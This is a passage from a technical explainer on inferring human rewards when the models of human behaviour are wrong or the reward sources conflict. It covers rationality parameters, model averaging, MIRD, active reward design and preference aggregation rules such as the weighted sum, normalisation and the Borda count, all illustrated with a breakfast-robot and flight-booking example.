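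A wrong beta can also mislead the robot when the rest of the model is right. Suppose Alice makes a mistake and earns 2 points fewer than she could have. Ghosal and colleagues show that the probability of that choice under her true reward is at most exp(−2β). This is 14% if the robot assumes a beta of 1, but less than 1 in 20,000 with a beta of 5, so a single mistake could convince the robot that her true reward is wrong. Underestimating beta is safer. If Alice never makes mistakes, her true reward stays among the best-fitting ones at any beta, and a low value only makes the robot less sure of it.

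In simulations, Ghosal and colleagues estimated beta separately for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops by asking simulated people to pursue known rewards. When these people were Boltzmann-rational, the estimates worked almost as well as the true values. The estimates also helped when the people were myopic or focused on intense moments, but not when they were optimistic. A correct model of the bias often did much better than a well-chosen beta.

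The best type of feedback also depended on beta. Demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people were reliable, but less informative when they were not. An unreliable person can make many different mistakes in a demonstration, whereas a comparison has only two options, and the robot can choose an informative pair. This weakens the case for always starting with demonstrations. The theorem by Bıyık and colleagues assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational, but it doesn't help a robot that misjudges how reliable they are.

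Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people, who gave demonstrations using deliberately slippery controls. Estimating beta helped with the demonstrations but made little difference to the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the robot could choose which type of feedback to request. The study was small, and the method requires people to pursue a reward someone else has given them.

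### Staying unsure about beta

If we don't know how reliable Alice is, we can give the robot a prior over beta and let it average:

P(r | d) ∝ P(r) × Σ P(β) P(d | r, β)

where the sum runs over the possible values of beta. This makes a single mistake less damaging. Suppose Alice picks an option that is 4 points worse than the alternative. If the robot is certain that beta is 2, it puts the probability of that choice at about 1 in 3,000 under her true reward. If it allows a 10% chance that beta is 0 and she chose at random, the probability rises to about 1 in 20.

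Alice's reliability may also vary from one choice to the next. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set a separate beta for each comparison when training language models on human preferences. A second language model estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the person's choice, and the method then sets:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

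The threshold θ determines how much suspicion it takes to discount a comparison, and k determines how abruptly the discount sets in. The estimate depends on both the question and the answer the person chose. Many people who read a description of Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. A correct answer is useful evidence, and a method that discounted every answer to the question would lose it.

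Horter and colleagues built a training set in which three out of every four preferences favoured the biased answer. The model answered 42.4% of the test questions correctly before this training, 1.7% after training with a fixed beta, and 67.6% after training with their method. Changing the fixed beta made almost no difference, because it changes the weight of every comparison equally and so leaves the biased answers in the majority.

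The gains depended heavily on whether the judge could recognise the bias. For 21 types of bias, the judge was right more than 85% of the time, and accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points over the fixed-beta model. For four types, the judge was close to guessing, and accuracy rose by at most 1 point. The researchers also generated the preferences themselves, from questions with known correct answers. Alice's choice between cake and toast has no known correct answer, so a judge that classed her choice of cake as a lapse would be imposing its own standard for what she should want.

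### Habit and deliberation in one model

People also do some things without much thought. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, combine habit and deliberation in a single formula:

π(s) = ν × habit(s) + (1 − ν) × Boltzmann(s)

Heitzig and Potham model a person as following a habit with probability ν and otherwise choosing by Boltzmann rationality. They use this model to estimate how many goals people could achieve, without inferring which goals those people have, but the same formula could serve as a likelihood for reward inference.

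Suppose Alice eats cake out of habit on half of mornings. On the other mornings she thinks about it, and picks the breakfast she wants 90% of the time. If she wants cake, she eats it on 95% of all mornings, and if she wants toast, she still eats cake on 55%. Eating cake once therefore favours the cake reward by only 0.95 to 0.55, or 1.7 to 1. Without the habit, it would be 9 to 1. Eating toast still favours the toast reward by 9 to 1, because she never eats toast out of habit. The robot should therefore pay most attention to the mornings when Alice departs from her habit.

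### A broader model that includes the true one

Another option is to use one model broad enough to include the truth, even if we don't know which part of it is true. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops this idea for people who misjudge what an AI system has done. In an earlier experiment cited in the paper, evaluators watching a video thought a simulated robot hand was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. If we knew what the evaluators believed, we could interpret their approval as approval of grasping.

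Lang and Forré assume that the true value of a behaviour is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the person cares about it. The person's rating uses the same weights but the features they believe are present:

true value = Σ (actual amount of feature) × (weight)

rating = Σ (believed amount of feature) × (weight)

A human belief model specifies the features, how they relate to actual behaviour, what people believe they see and which weights are possible. Some ambiguity remains if changing the weights could alter the true value of some behaviour without changing any rating. For example, suppose a programmer rates four pieces of code and never notices a security flaw in one of them. Her ratings are compatible with any weight on security flaws, including a positive one. If she also rates a fifth piece and notices the flaw there, the ratings determine the weight, even though she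 still misjudges the piece whose flaw she missed.

One model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of true values and ratings that the other allows. If a broad model covers the true one and leaves no ambiguity, the robot can recover the true values without identifying the true model. This is a strong argument for using broad models, but Lang and Forré also prove that a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers.

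Their example about children's stories shows the drawback of a broader model. A child rates three stories that vary in rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling and moral lessons, but none of them is scary. If we assume that the weights on scariness and moral lessons are exact opposites, we can work out from the three ratings how much the child likes scary stories. A broader model without this assumption also covers children who like both, but then we can't infer anything about scariness from the ratings, and somebody has to show the child a scary story. If we keep broadening the model until it allows every possible planner, we return to the problem of the anti-rational Alice.

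Lang and Forré suggest that foundation models (large models trained on broad data) could provide features rich enough to cover human beliefs. Their work is theoretical and assumes that people's ratings are exact.

### Why Bayesian averaging does not stay mixed

The obvious way to keep several separate models is to give each a probability and average over them:

P(r | d) = Σ P(m | d) × P(r | d, m)

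where the sum runs over the models m. The robot updates the probability of each model by how well it predicts Alice's choices. With two models, the odds after n observations are:

odds after n observations = prior odds × (ratio for observation 1) × … × (ratio for observation n)

Each ratio is the probability the first model gave the observation, divided by the probability the second gave it. Suppose both models are wrong, but the first gives each observation a probability 5% higher than the second does. If the robot starts with equal odds, they reach 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000 to 1, after 200 observations. A robot that observes one breakfast a day has therefore abandoned the second model in under seven months. Starting with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the second model only delays this by 142 observations.

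This is how Bayes' rule should work if one of the models is true. The formula assumes that a single model produced every breakfast and that the robot just doesn't know which one. The mixture of habit and deliberation doesn't collapse, because it allows Alice to act from either one on any given morning. But a prior over beta can collapse if the robot assumes that Alice has the same beta every day. The robot will then settle on the value that fits best, even if she isn't Boltzmann-rational at all.

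The winning model is the one that best predicts what Alice does, which may not be the one that best identifies what she wants. A model that treats all her cake as a free choice might predict her breakfasts slightly better than a crude model of weak will and still be wrong about her wishes. Even a slight difference in fit soon makes the robot confident in the better predictor. If two models make identical predictions, as the rational and anti-rational planners with opposite rewards do, every likelihood ratio is 1, so their relative odds always depend on the prior.

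### Tempered updating and stacking

Statisticians have developed ways to combine models when none of them is true. In tempered updating, each observation counts for less:

P(m | d) ∝ P(m) × P(d | m)^η

with η between 0 and 1. If η is 0.1, the odds after 200 observations are about 2.7 to 1 instead of 17,000 to 1. But they still reach 17,000 to 1 after 2,000 observations, so a fixed η only slows the collapse. To keep both models in play indefinitely, η has to shrink as the data grow, and somebody has to decide how quickly.

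Stacking drops the assumption that one model produced all the data. It chooses the weights w that make the combined prediction as accurate as possible, by maximising:

Σ log( Σ wₘ P(dᵢ | the other data, m) )

The outer sum runs over the observations and the inner one over the models. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Each model is fitted without the observation it predicts, so memorising the data does not help.

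Suppose Alice eats 110 breakfasts at home and 90 in a café. A home model gives a probability of 0.9 to what she actually eats at home and 0.3 to what she eats in the café, and a café model does the reverse. Bayesian averaging favours the home model by 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion to 1, because it predicts better than the café model on 20 more breakfasts than it predicts worse. Stacking gives the home model a weight of 0.6 and the café model a weight of 0.4. The stacked weights are more useful if Alice chooses differently in the two places, though a model that took her location into account would be better still.

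Neither technique is an established part of reward inference. Ghosal and colleagues estimated one beta for each type of feedback and Horter and colleagues assigned one to each comparison, so neither team had to combine rival models in this way. Stacking would also be harder to check here than in ordinary forecasting, because we can observe what Alice eats for breakfast but never her reward. A weight of 0.6 on the home model tells us how much it contributes to predicting her breakfasts, not how likely it is that the reward inferred from that model is hers.

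## Widening the set of candidate rewards when sources conflict

Sometimes nobody has a good enough model of Alice to explain why she says "toast" but eats cake. At least one of the robot's sources must then be confidently wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore want the robot to spread its belief over many possible rewards, instead of averaging the two answers, until it learns more.

The case for widening the set of candidate rewards depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A robot that is too uncertain wastes some time asking Alice a question she finds obvious, but one that is too certain may use the last of the flour on the wrong breakfast.

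The proposal takes two finished reward functions, one from each source, with weights θ̃¹ and θ̃² on the same features. It produces a probability distribution over the true weights, θ*.

### Acting while unsure

How wide this distribution should be depends on what the robot will use it for. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that a household robot shouldn't have to learn how to paint the walls before it bakes a cake. It needs to do something useful now, while keeping the ability to serve Alice well once it knows more.

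To preserve that ability, they adapt a method by Turner and colleagues (2019) called attainable utility preservation. Let Q_r(s, a) be the most reward the robot can still expect, according to reward r, after taking action a in state s. Let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The impact of an action is the value it destroys, averaged over the candidate rewards:

Impact(s, a) = E_r[max(Q_r(s, ∅) − Q_r(s, a), 0)]

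The robot picks the action with the highest value of Q(s, a) − λ Impact(s, a), where λ sets how much it gives up to keep its options open.

Suppose the robot has enough flour for one breakfast, λ is 1, and Alice is equally likely to want cake or toast. Getting the one she wants is worth 3 points. Making dough rules out neither food, since both begin with dough, and the robot can still make a breakfast worth 1.5 points on average. Baking the cake is also worth 1.5 points on average, but it has an impact of 1.5 because it rules out toast, so its score is 0. If we ignore any penalty for delay, the robot makes the dough and then waits.

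Turner and colleagues subtract the impact from the reward, which discourages any plan that ends in a high-impact step. Krasheninnikov and colleagues subtract it only when the robot chooses its next action, so the robot can start such a plan and pause just before the step that would destroy an option.

### Four desiderata

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose four desiderata, or properties that a good distribution would have.

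Suppose each source gets a few weights wrong, independently of the other. Where the two disagree about a feature, one of them is probably right, but it may be a different one each time. The distribution should therefore include every reward that takes each weight from one source or the other:

Θ = {θ : θᵢ = θ̃ᵢ¹ or θ̃ᵢ² for every feature i}

If the sources' weights on cake, toast and pasta are (3, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1), this set also contains (3, 3, 1) and (0, 0, 1). The reward (0, 0, 1) covers the possibility that each source overrates one food and Alice wants pasta.

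The sources may also be wrong about how much one feature matters compared with another, so the distribution should support every trade-off θᵢ/θⱼ between the sources' values. For example, an assistant has to book one of four flights: $1 for 9 hours, $2 for 5 hours, $6 for 2 hours or $9 for 1 hour. Alice says she wants the shortest flight, which suggests weights of (−1, −9) on dollars and hours. But she usually buys cheap flights, which suggests (−9, −1). The $9 flight is best under the first weights and the $1 flight under the second. The $6 flight is best under weights of (−1, −2), so the assistant should consider those too. Taking each weight from one source or the other wouldn't produce a reward that favors the $6 flight, because it adds only (−1, −1) and (−9, −9), and the $2 flight is best under both.

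The distribution should also be informative where the sources agree. If both lead the robot to wash the dishes with soap, it shouldn't have to ask about soap. Write F(θ) for the feature expectations of a robot that optimises θ. The strong version of this desideratum is:

if Fᵢ(θ̃¹) = Fᵢ(θ̃²), then Fᵢ(θ*) = Fᵢ(θ̃¹) for every θ* in the distribution

A medium version applies only when the two behaviours match on every feature. A weak version also requires every reward in Θ to lead to that same behaviour.

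Finally, the two original behaviours should be about equally likely when the robot optimises a reward drawn from the distribution:

p(F(θ) = F(θ̃¹)) ≈ p(F(θ) = F(θ̃²))

This balance matters because an action's impact is averaged over the candidates. If nearly all of them lead to toast, ruling out cake has little impact, so the robot will make toast.

These properties can conflict. The more the robot relies on agreement between its sources, the less protection it has when both are wrong.

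### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

Multitask Inverse Reward Design, or MIRD, is the method that Krasheninnikov and colleagues developed to meet some of these desiderata. Like inverse reward design, it treats a reward as evidence about good behaviour in a particular environment. It assumes that the two rewards describe good behaviour for two different tasks, and looks for single rewards that would produce a mixture of both behaviours. It generates one candidate at a time:

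1. Draw a mixing weight b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a number of mornings. On each morning, a simulated cook follows the cake reward with probability b and the toast reward otherwise.
3. Use inverse reinforcement learning to find one reward that explains all of these mornings, as if a single person had done the cooking.
4. Keep that reward and start again with a new b.

The rewards that the method keeps are samples from the distribution.

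Suppose the simulated cook makes cake on seven mornings out of ten and toast on three. If a person is Boltzmann-rational with a reliability of 1 and chooses only between those two, the reward that explains this gives cake ln(7/3), or about 0.85, points more than toast. If all ten mornings have cake, the inferred reward favours cake much more strongly. In the experiments, the researchers drew b from a U-shaped distribution, so about 41% of the draws were below 0.1 or above 0.9.

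The inverse reinforcement learning method, from Ziebart (2010), finds a reward whose feature expectations match those of the behaviour it has to explain. Theorem 1 follows from this. Every reward θ* in the distribution satisfies:

F(θ*) = α F(θ̃¹) + (1 − α) F(θ̃²), for some α between 0 and 1

If both original rewards lead the robot to use the same amount of soap, every candidate reward does too, so MIRD meets the strong version of informativeness. It also meets the balance condition, as long as b is equally likely to favour either source.

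Theorem 2 is a bound on the worst case. If θᵗʳᵘᵉ is what Alice really wants, then:

lowest θᵗʳᵘᵉ·F(θ) over all θ in the distribution = the smaller of θᵗʳᵘᵉ·F(θ̃¹) and θᵗʳᵘᵉ·F(θ̃²)

This follows because a weighted average of two numbers is never lower than the smaller one. If cake is worth 1 point to Alice and toast is worth 5, a candidate that leads to cake 70% of the time and toast otherwise is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2 points, and no candidate is worth less than 1.

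This guarantee is limited. If Alice can no longer eat wheat, both sources lead to food that makes her ill, and so does every candidate. A robot that tossed a coin between the two original rewards would have the same worst case. The theorem also assumes that the robot follows a single reward from the distribution and plans with the same amount of noise as the simulated cook. It doesn't cover a robot that compares all the candidates and decides to wait, which may leave Alice with no breakfast.

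MIRD also does badly on trade-offs, as the example of the four flights shows. The simulated customers buy only the $1 flight or the $9 flight. For both, dollars and hours add up to 10, while for the two flights in between they add up to 7 and 8. If half of the customers buy each extreme, only positive weights on both cost and time can explain why nobody buys the flights in between. This does no harm while the same four flights are on offer, but an assistant using that reward would prefer a new flight that cost $20 and took 20 hours. Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that a distribution for use in a new environment needs to contain the true reward, not just one that produces the right behaviour in the old environment.

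### The independent-features variant

In a variant called MIRD-IF, the cook on each simulated morning follows a reward drawn from the larger set Θ, which includes every combination of the two sources' weights. b becomes a list of probabilities, with one entry for each combination. The cook now makes pasta on some simulated mornings, so some of the inferred rewards favour pasta.

MIRD-IF supports both the mixed rewards and the trade-offs in between, and it keeps the balance between behaviours. However, it meets only the weak version of informativeness. It also loses the worst-case bound, since a robot following one of its candidates might do something that neither original reward would have led to and that Alice likes even less. The number of combinations doubles with every feature on which the sources disagree, so twenty such features give more than a million.

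### Flour or dough?

Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared seven methods in a small grid world called Cooking. The robot can turn flour into dough and then dough into cake or avocado toast, or turn flour directly into pasta. It can't undo any of these steps. The robot used the option-preserving rule described above. The researchers repeated each test with five random seeds.

| Method | Candidate rewards | Informative where sources agree | Includes mixed rewards | Includes trade-offs in between | Balanced |
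|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | The weighted sum of the two | Medium | No | No | No |
| Gaussian | A bell curve around the average | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Averages of the two sources | All weighted averages of the two | Medium | No | No | Roughly |
| Averages of mixed rewards | All weighted averages of rewards in Θ | Weak | Yes | Yes | Roughly |
| Uniform points | Each reward in Θ, equally likely | Weak | Yes | No | Yes |
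| MIRD | Rewards that explain mixtures of the two behaviours | Strong | No | No | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Rewards that explain mixtures of all the behaviours from Θ | Weak | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In one test, the two sources gave cake, toast and pasta weights of (3, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1). The additive method produces a single reward, so the robot had no options to preserve and immediately made cake or toast. With MIRD, or with averages of the two sources, the robot made dough and stopped, because no candidate in these distributions favours pasta. Any weighted average, for instance, gives cake or toast a weight of at least 1.5, and pasta only 1. The other four methods include rewards that favour pasta, so the robot did not use the flour.

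Which robot did the right thing depends on the desideratum. If the sources make independent mistakes about each food, Alice may want pasta, and the robot should keep the flour. If the behaviour they agree on is informative, the robot should make dough, because both sources lead to that. The two rewards are the same in either case, so we can't use them to determine which assumption is correct. Keeping the flour means the robot hasn't started on breakfast, even though both sources would have had it make dough, while making dough rules out pasta, which has some value under both sources.

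A wide distribution can also stop the robot from acting when the sources agree. In another test, a written reward gave cake a weight of 1. There was already a cake in the kitchen, and an algorithm that infers Alice's wishes from the state of the room gave cake a weight of about 0.1. With six of the methods, the robot made another cake. The Gaussian method produced a distribution with a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which leaves a 22% chance that Alice dislikes cake, so the robot kept its options open by not baking one.

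The researchers also tested what happens when one source uses larger numbers. They gave toast a weight of 1 in one reward and varied the weight of cake in the other from 0.01 to 0.7. With the additive method, the robot always made toast. With MIRD and MIRD-IF, the toast reward overwhelmed the cake reward least often. Both methods compare the behaviours that the rewards lead to, and a robot following only the cake reward makes cake whether the weight is 0.01 or 0.7.

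The imbalance affected MIRD less than MIRD-IF. Taking each weight from either source gives four combinations here. Two of them lead to toast, one leads to cake and one favours neither, so MIRD-IF slightly favours toast from the start. Under both methods, the agent sometimes did nothing when it should have made dough, because the inference step can give dough a negative weight when its input contains only toast.

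Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend MIRD when the robot has to act on the distribution, and MIRD-IF when including the true reward is more important. If the robot only needs to preserve its options, they think the much simpler uniform points method works well too.

### What nobody has tested

The Cooking tests show how each method behaves when the designer's assumptions are known, but they provide no evidence about how real sources conflict. In most of the tests, the researchers wrote both rewards by hand. Their method also combines only two rewards, and both have to be linear in the same features. The robot needs to know how its environment works, and the environment has to be small enough to list every state. In a realistic setting, running inverse reinforcement learning for every sample could take too much computation. The researchers suggest that neural networks that represent uncertainty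 might avoid this, and they also suggest replacing one of the rewards with an imitation policy.

Little later work has taken up these suggestions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites the paper's strategies for combining conflicting rewards, but there seems to be no published extension of MIRD and no direct test of it on larger problems or with real people.

More recent research has mostly continued to pool the evidence. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) found that learning from several types of feedback together often helped. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the likelihoods of demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops, and approximates the posterior with neural networks. It also tests the situation that worries Krasheninnikov and colleagues, in which the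 system has the wrong model of one type of feedback.

When the comparisons, ratings or stops were faulty, the combined system kept at least 90% of its performance in two grid worlds, while systems that learned from only one of those types kept between 22% and 79%. But when the demonstrator acted almost at random and the system modelled those choices as near-perfect, the combined system kept only 38% of its performance in one grid world and 50% in the other. It had one demonstration, 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops, so a single source modelled as too reliable can outweigh hundreds of other pieces of evidence.

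These results support pooling when mistakes are mostly random, since other feedback can compensate for them. But the combined system had more feedback in total, which may explain part of its advantage. Baur and colleagues simulated all the feedback and left systematic human biases to future work. Alice's remarks are biased in the same direction every time, so we can't tell from this experiment whether pooling would work for her.

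### Asking which candidate is right

Widening the distribution is most useful if the robot can narrow it again by asking questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues designed some of their desiderata with this in mind, but they didn't test it. Questions can't lead the robot to a reward missing from its candidates, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability that starts at zero. If no candidate favours pasta, the robot will never conclude that Alice wants pasta, whatever she answers. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) proves that the learner's belief eventually settles on the true reward under its algorithm, but this also requires the true reward to be a candidate.

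In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) developed a way to ask about rewards directly. In their example, Alice would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She gives a shopping assistant a reward that penalises price, sees it choose a $6 flight with a layover, and adds a penalty for layovers. The assistant then picks the $7 direct flight she wants, so she stops revising the reward. She has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, because none of the assistant's mistakes involved one, and it later buys her an overnight flight.

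Inverse reward design would correctly leave the assistant unsure about overnight flights, but the assistant can learn from Alice's reward only which flight she likes best. To find out more, it can offer her two rewards, neither of which leads to the $7 flight. One leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. When she chooses the second, the assistant learns that she would pay more to avoid flying at night.

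To choose a question, the assistant uses the same rule as Bıyık and colleagues, and subtracts Alice's likely uncertainty about her answer, w, from its own:

information gain = H(w) − E_r[H(w | r)]

Here H measures uncertainty, and E_r is an average over the rewards, r, that she might have.

Mindermann and colleagues tested this in simulated flight shopping and navigation, mostly with a million candidate rewards. Carefully chosen questions did much better than random ones and often identified the true reward. Questions with few options were less informative at first than questions with many, but after about five questions they led to better choices in new environments. This was because they made the simulated person compare options that were not the best available.

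In one experiment, the robot assumed the true reward was linear, but it actually depended on combinations of features. Asking questions didn't correct this error, because the robot interpreted every answer using the same wrong assumption. It became confident and still made poor choices. The simulated people also answered exactly as the robot's model predicted. A real Alice might give a less useful answer. If the robot asks her about breakfast in front of the friends she wants to impress, she will probably say "toast" again.

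A more recent method widens the robot's belief only about features where what it learned may be unreliable. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a person who teaches a robot to carry coffee but pays little attention to how close it gets to people. An existing technique uses the demonstrations to detect which features the teacher neglected. The robot discards what it learned about distance to people, starting again with a wide belief about that feature, and keeps what it learned about the others. It also assumes that irrelevant objects, such as an apple, have a weight near zero. Its questions then automatically focus on the neglected feature.

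In simulation, this robot scored 13.0% higher after five questions, and 11.3% higher after ten, than a robot that started from everything it had inferred from the demonstrations. In a study with 12 people, it also learned the reward better, and it improved further when it told people which feature to focus on. For that study, the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features.

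In the simulations with one neglected feature, when people were told where to focus, performance improved over the first few questions and then declined. People who considered only the distance to a person gave the robot no information about how to weigh it against the distance to a laptop.

Merker and colleagues study gaps in a single source and don't test what happens when two confident sources conflict. But their results show that unnecessary doubt can be harmful. When the robot wrongly judged that the teacher had neglected a feature, it discarded good information and made worse choices until the answers to its questions replaced that information.

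## Adding, voting and bargaining among candidate objectives

Sometimes Alice's assistant has to book a flight before she can answer any questions. It then needs an aggregation rule to choose one flight based on the remaining candidate objectives. Economists and voting theorists have studied such rules for decades, though mostly for groups of people who disagree.

This example uses the same four flights as before. Alice's remarks suggest weights of (−1, −9) on dollars and hours, which we call the speed objective. Her past bookings suggest (−9, −1), the price objective.

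| Flight | Cost | Hours | Speed objective | Price objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 | 9 | −82 | −18 |
| B | $2 | 5 | −47 | −23 |
| C | $6 | 2 | −24 | −56 |
| D | $9 | 1 | −18 | −82 |

The two objectives rank the flights in opposite orders.

### The weighted sum

The simplest rule multiplies each candidate's score by a weight and adds the results:

W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

Here uᵢ(x) is the score of option x under candidate i. With equal weights, the totals for A to D are −100, −70, −80 and −100, so the assistant books B.

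The best argument for the sum is Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) restates it for reinforcement learning. The theorem assumes that each candidate, and the objective that combines them, satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. These are consistency conditions on choices under uncertainty, and an agent that meets them acts as if it were maximising the average of some score. The theorem also assumes Pareto indifference, which means that if each candidate scores two options equally, the combined objective must too. Under these assumptions, the combined objective has to be a weighted sum of the candidates, plus a constant, with the same weights in every situation.

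For example, a $5 flight that takes 5 hours would score −50 by both objectives. A coin toss between A and D also scores −50 on average by both, so the combined objective must give the flight and the coin toss the same value. By the axioms, the coin toss's value is halfway between the values of A and D, so the $5 flight's value must be too. The same argument applies to every other such mixture, and only a weighted sum (plus a constant) satisfies all of these conditions.

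According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), most technical arguments for aggregating preferences in AI alignment appeal to this theorem. The paper argues that other rules may often work better in practice, even for someone who accepts the weighted sum as an ideal. However, *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that small violations of the theorem's Pareto condition still lead to something close to a weighted sum.

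The theorem assumes that all the objectives use the same probabilities. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) shows that fixed weights are not enough when a system serves two people with different beliefs. Each person's weight has to change over time, in proportion to the probability that their beliefs assigned to what the system has since observed.

Summing objectives also causes problems when they discount the future differently. In an example from Pitis, an agent chooses each day between work and play. Play is worth 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 a day with a discount factor of 0.9. Working every day is worth 3.00, but playing today and working from tomorrow is worth 3.20, so the agent plays today. It makes the same calculation every day and so plays forever, which is worth only 1.00. Pitis proves that no reward based only on the current state and action can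 combine such objectives and keep the agent's plans consistent. Doing so requires keeping track of the past, which takes one extra parameter for each objective.

### The problem of common units

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't specify the weights, so the sum still depends on the scale of each objective, as in the cake and pasta example. If we triple every score in the speed objective, the totals become −264, −164, −128 and −136, and the assistant books C.

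Measuring both objectives in dollars doesn't solve this, because we could just as well measure both in hours and get a different result. To use dollars, we divide the price objective by 9, which gives each dollar a weight of −1, as in the speed objective. Flight D then has the highest sum. To use hours, we divide the speed objective by 9 instead, and flight A has the highest sum. Any of the four flights can have the highest sum, depending on the units, even though neither objective's ranking changes.

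Watching Alice doesn't solve this problem. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) point out in *Policy Aggregation* that multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant leaves the best policy unchanged, so a person's optimal behaviour can't reveal the scale. Boltzmann rationality links the size of a difference in reward to how often people make mistakes, but the choice probabilities depend only on beta times the reward. An assistant that assumes a beta of 1 will infer scores three times as large as one that assumes a beta of 3. A guess about how reliable Alice's remarks are could therefore change her flight from B to C.

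### Normalising the scores

One response is to put every candidate on the same scale before adding. Range normalisation gives each candidate's worst option 0 and its best option 1:

û(x) = (u(x) − lowest u) / (highest u − lowest u)

The speed objective then gives the flights 0, 0.55, 0.91 and 1, and the price objective gives them 1, 0.92, 0.41 and 0. B wins with a total of 1.47, ahead of C with 1.31. Tripling one objective's scores no longer changes the result.

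Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, show that the range-normalised sum is the only rule that meets all their conditions. They start from Harsanyi's theorem and require that swapping two candidates' preferences doesn't change the result. They also require that adding or removing an option doesn't change how the rule ranks the others if, for every candidate, the option's score equals that of some mixture of the others. The $5 flight is such an option, since −50 lies inside both ranges.

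Variance normalisation divides by the standard deviation instead, which measures how spread out the scores are:

û(x) = (u(x) − average u) / (standard deviation of u)

This uses all the options instead of just the best and worst. The two standard deviations here are almost equal, at 25.1 and 26.0, so B wins again.

Both methods make the choice depend on which options are available. Suppose an airline adds flight E, which costs $20 and takes 2 hours. Nobody should choose it, because C takes just as long and costs $6. But E scores −182 on the price objective, which increases that objective's range from 64 to 164. Range normalisation then shrinks the price differences between the other flights, so B gets 1.52 and C gets 1.67. The assistant switches from B to C because E was added, even though it would never book E.

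Peitler and Schlag argue that the ranking of two options should depend to some extent on other options. In an example they take from Pearce, a planner chooses between two outcomes for five children. In the first, four of the children get 1,001 toys each instead of 1,000, but the fifth dies. The children prefer the first outcome to the second by four to one. The planner can see how little the extra toy matters only by comparing these outcomes with others, including ones in which the other children die.

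They also offer a version that normalises over every option that could exist, instead of only those currently available. The choice between B and C then doesn't change when E goes on or off sale. But somebody has to decide which flights count as possible, and if E counts, the assistant books C even when nobody is selling E.

Armstrong has proposed a similar normalisation for objectives about the future. It sets u to 1 for the expected result of the best policy for u and to 0 for the expected result of the worst:

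E[u | best policy for u] = 1 and E[u | worst policy for u] = 0

The result depends on what the person can do. An objective that counts total happiness has an enormous range for someone who could reshape the world, but a small one for most people. The range of an objective with steeply diminishing returns varies much less between them. Armstrong would base the range on what the person could realistically achieve, but then two people who differ only in ability could end up with different values.

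The result also depends on when we normalise. Suppose one objective can gain or lose a full point today but almost nothing afterwards, while another gains only if a person does the same thing every day for ten years. If we wait two days to normalise, the first objective's range will be tiny, so each remaining difference will count for far more. Armstrong proposes normalising only once. Critics object that people would almost certainly come to regret the weights they fixed. He replies that any method based on expected future values has this problem. The assistant has the same problem. If E is on sale only on Monday, weights set on Monday lead to C and weights set on Tuesday lead to B.

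### Borda count

Another way to avoid units is to use only rankings. Under the Borda count, each candidate gives an option one point for every option it ranks lower:

Borda(x) = the sum, over all candidates, of the number of options ranked below x

The speed objective gives 0 points to flight A, 1 to B, 2 to C and 3 to D. The price objective gives them 3, 2, 1 and 0, so all four flights tie at 3.

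The tie shows that the Borda count ignores how much better one option is than another. Moving from A to B loses only 5 points on the price objective and gains 35 on the speed objective, but the Borda count treats each change as one step. Adding a poor option can also change the result. Adding E breaks the tie in favour of C and D, which then have 5 Borda points each. Adding the $5, 5-hour flight instead, which is worse than B, gives B the most Borda points. An airline could therefore raise a flight's ranking by offering a slightly worse copy of it.

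A robot usually has far too many policies to rank one by one. Alamdari and colleagues represent all of them, including those that act partly at random, as points in a geometric shape, where each point gives how often a policy takes each action in each state. A policy's rank under an objective is the share of the shape's volume made up of policies that score worse on that objective, and its Borda score is the sum of these shares across objectives.

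This version also accounts for how far apart the flights are. Suppose the policies are all the ways of choosing among the four flights at random. B beats 33% of them on speed and 99% on price, for a total of 1.32. C beats 98% and 18%, for a total of 1.16. Some random mixtures of B and C score slightly higher than either.

*Policy Aggregation* proves that, however many objectives there are, some policy does at least as well on each objective as about 37% of all policies. It also develops a rule that maximises this guaranteed share. Finding the policy that ranks first on the most objectives is computationally hard even to approximate, and nobody knows whether an efficient algorithm exists for the Borda count. The paper uses an approximation that standard optimisation software can handle.

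They tested the rules on a simulated inspector who can monitor only one of five warehouses at a time. In one test, each of five simulated people cared about a different warehouse, and the researchers scaled their penalties at random. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well. The plain sum scored 0.44, while the Borda count and the rule that maximises the guaranteed share both scored 0.02. With ten people who cared about random sets of warehouses, the three rules scored 0.20, 0.10 and 0.06 respectively. The sum favoured people whose rewards happened to use large numbers.

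### Nash bargaining

Nash bargaining multiplies the candidates' gains instead of adding their scores:

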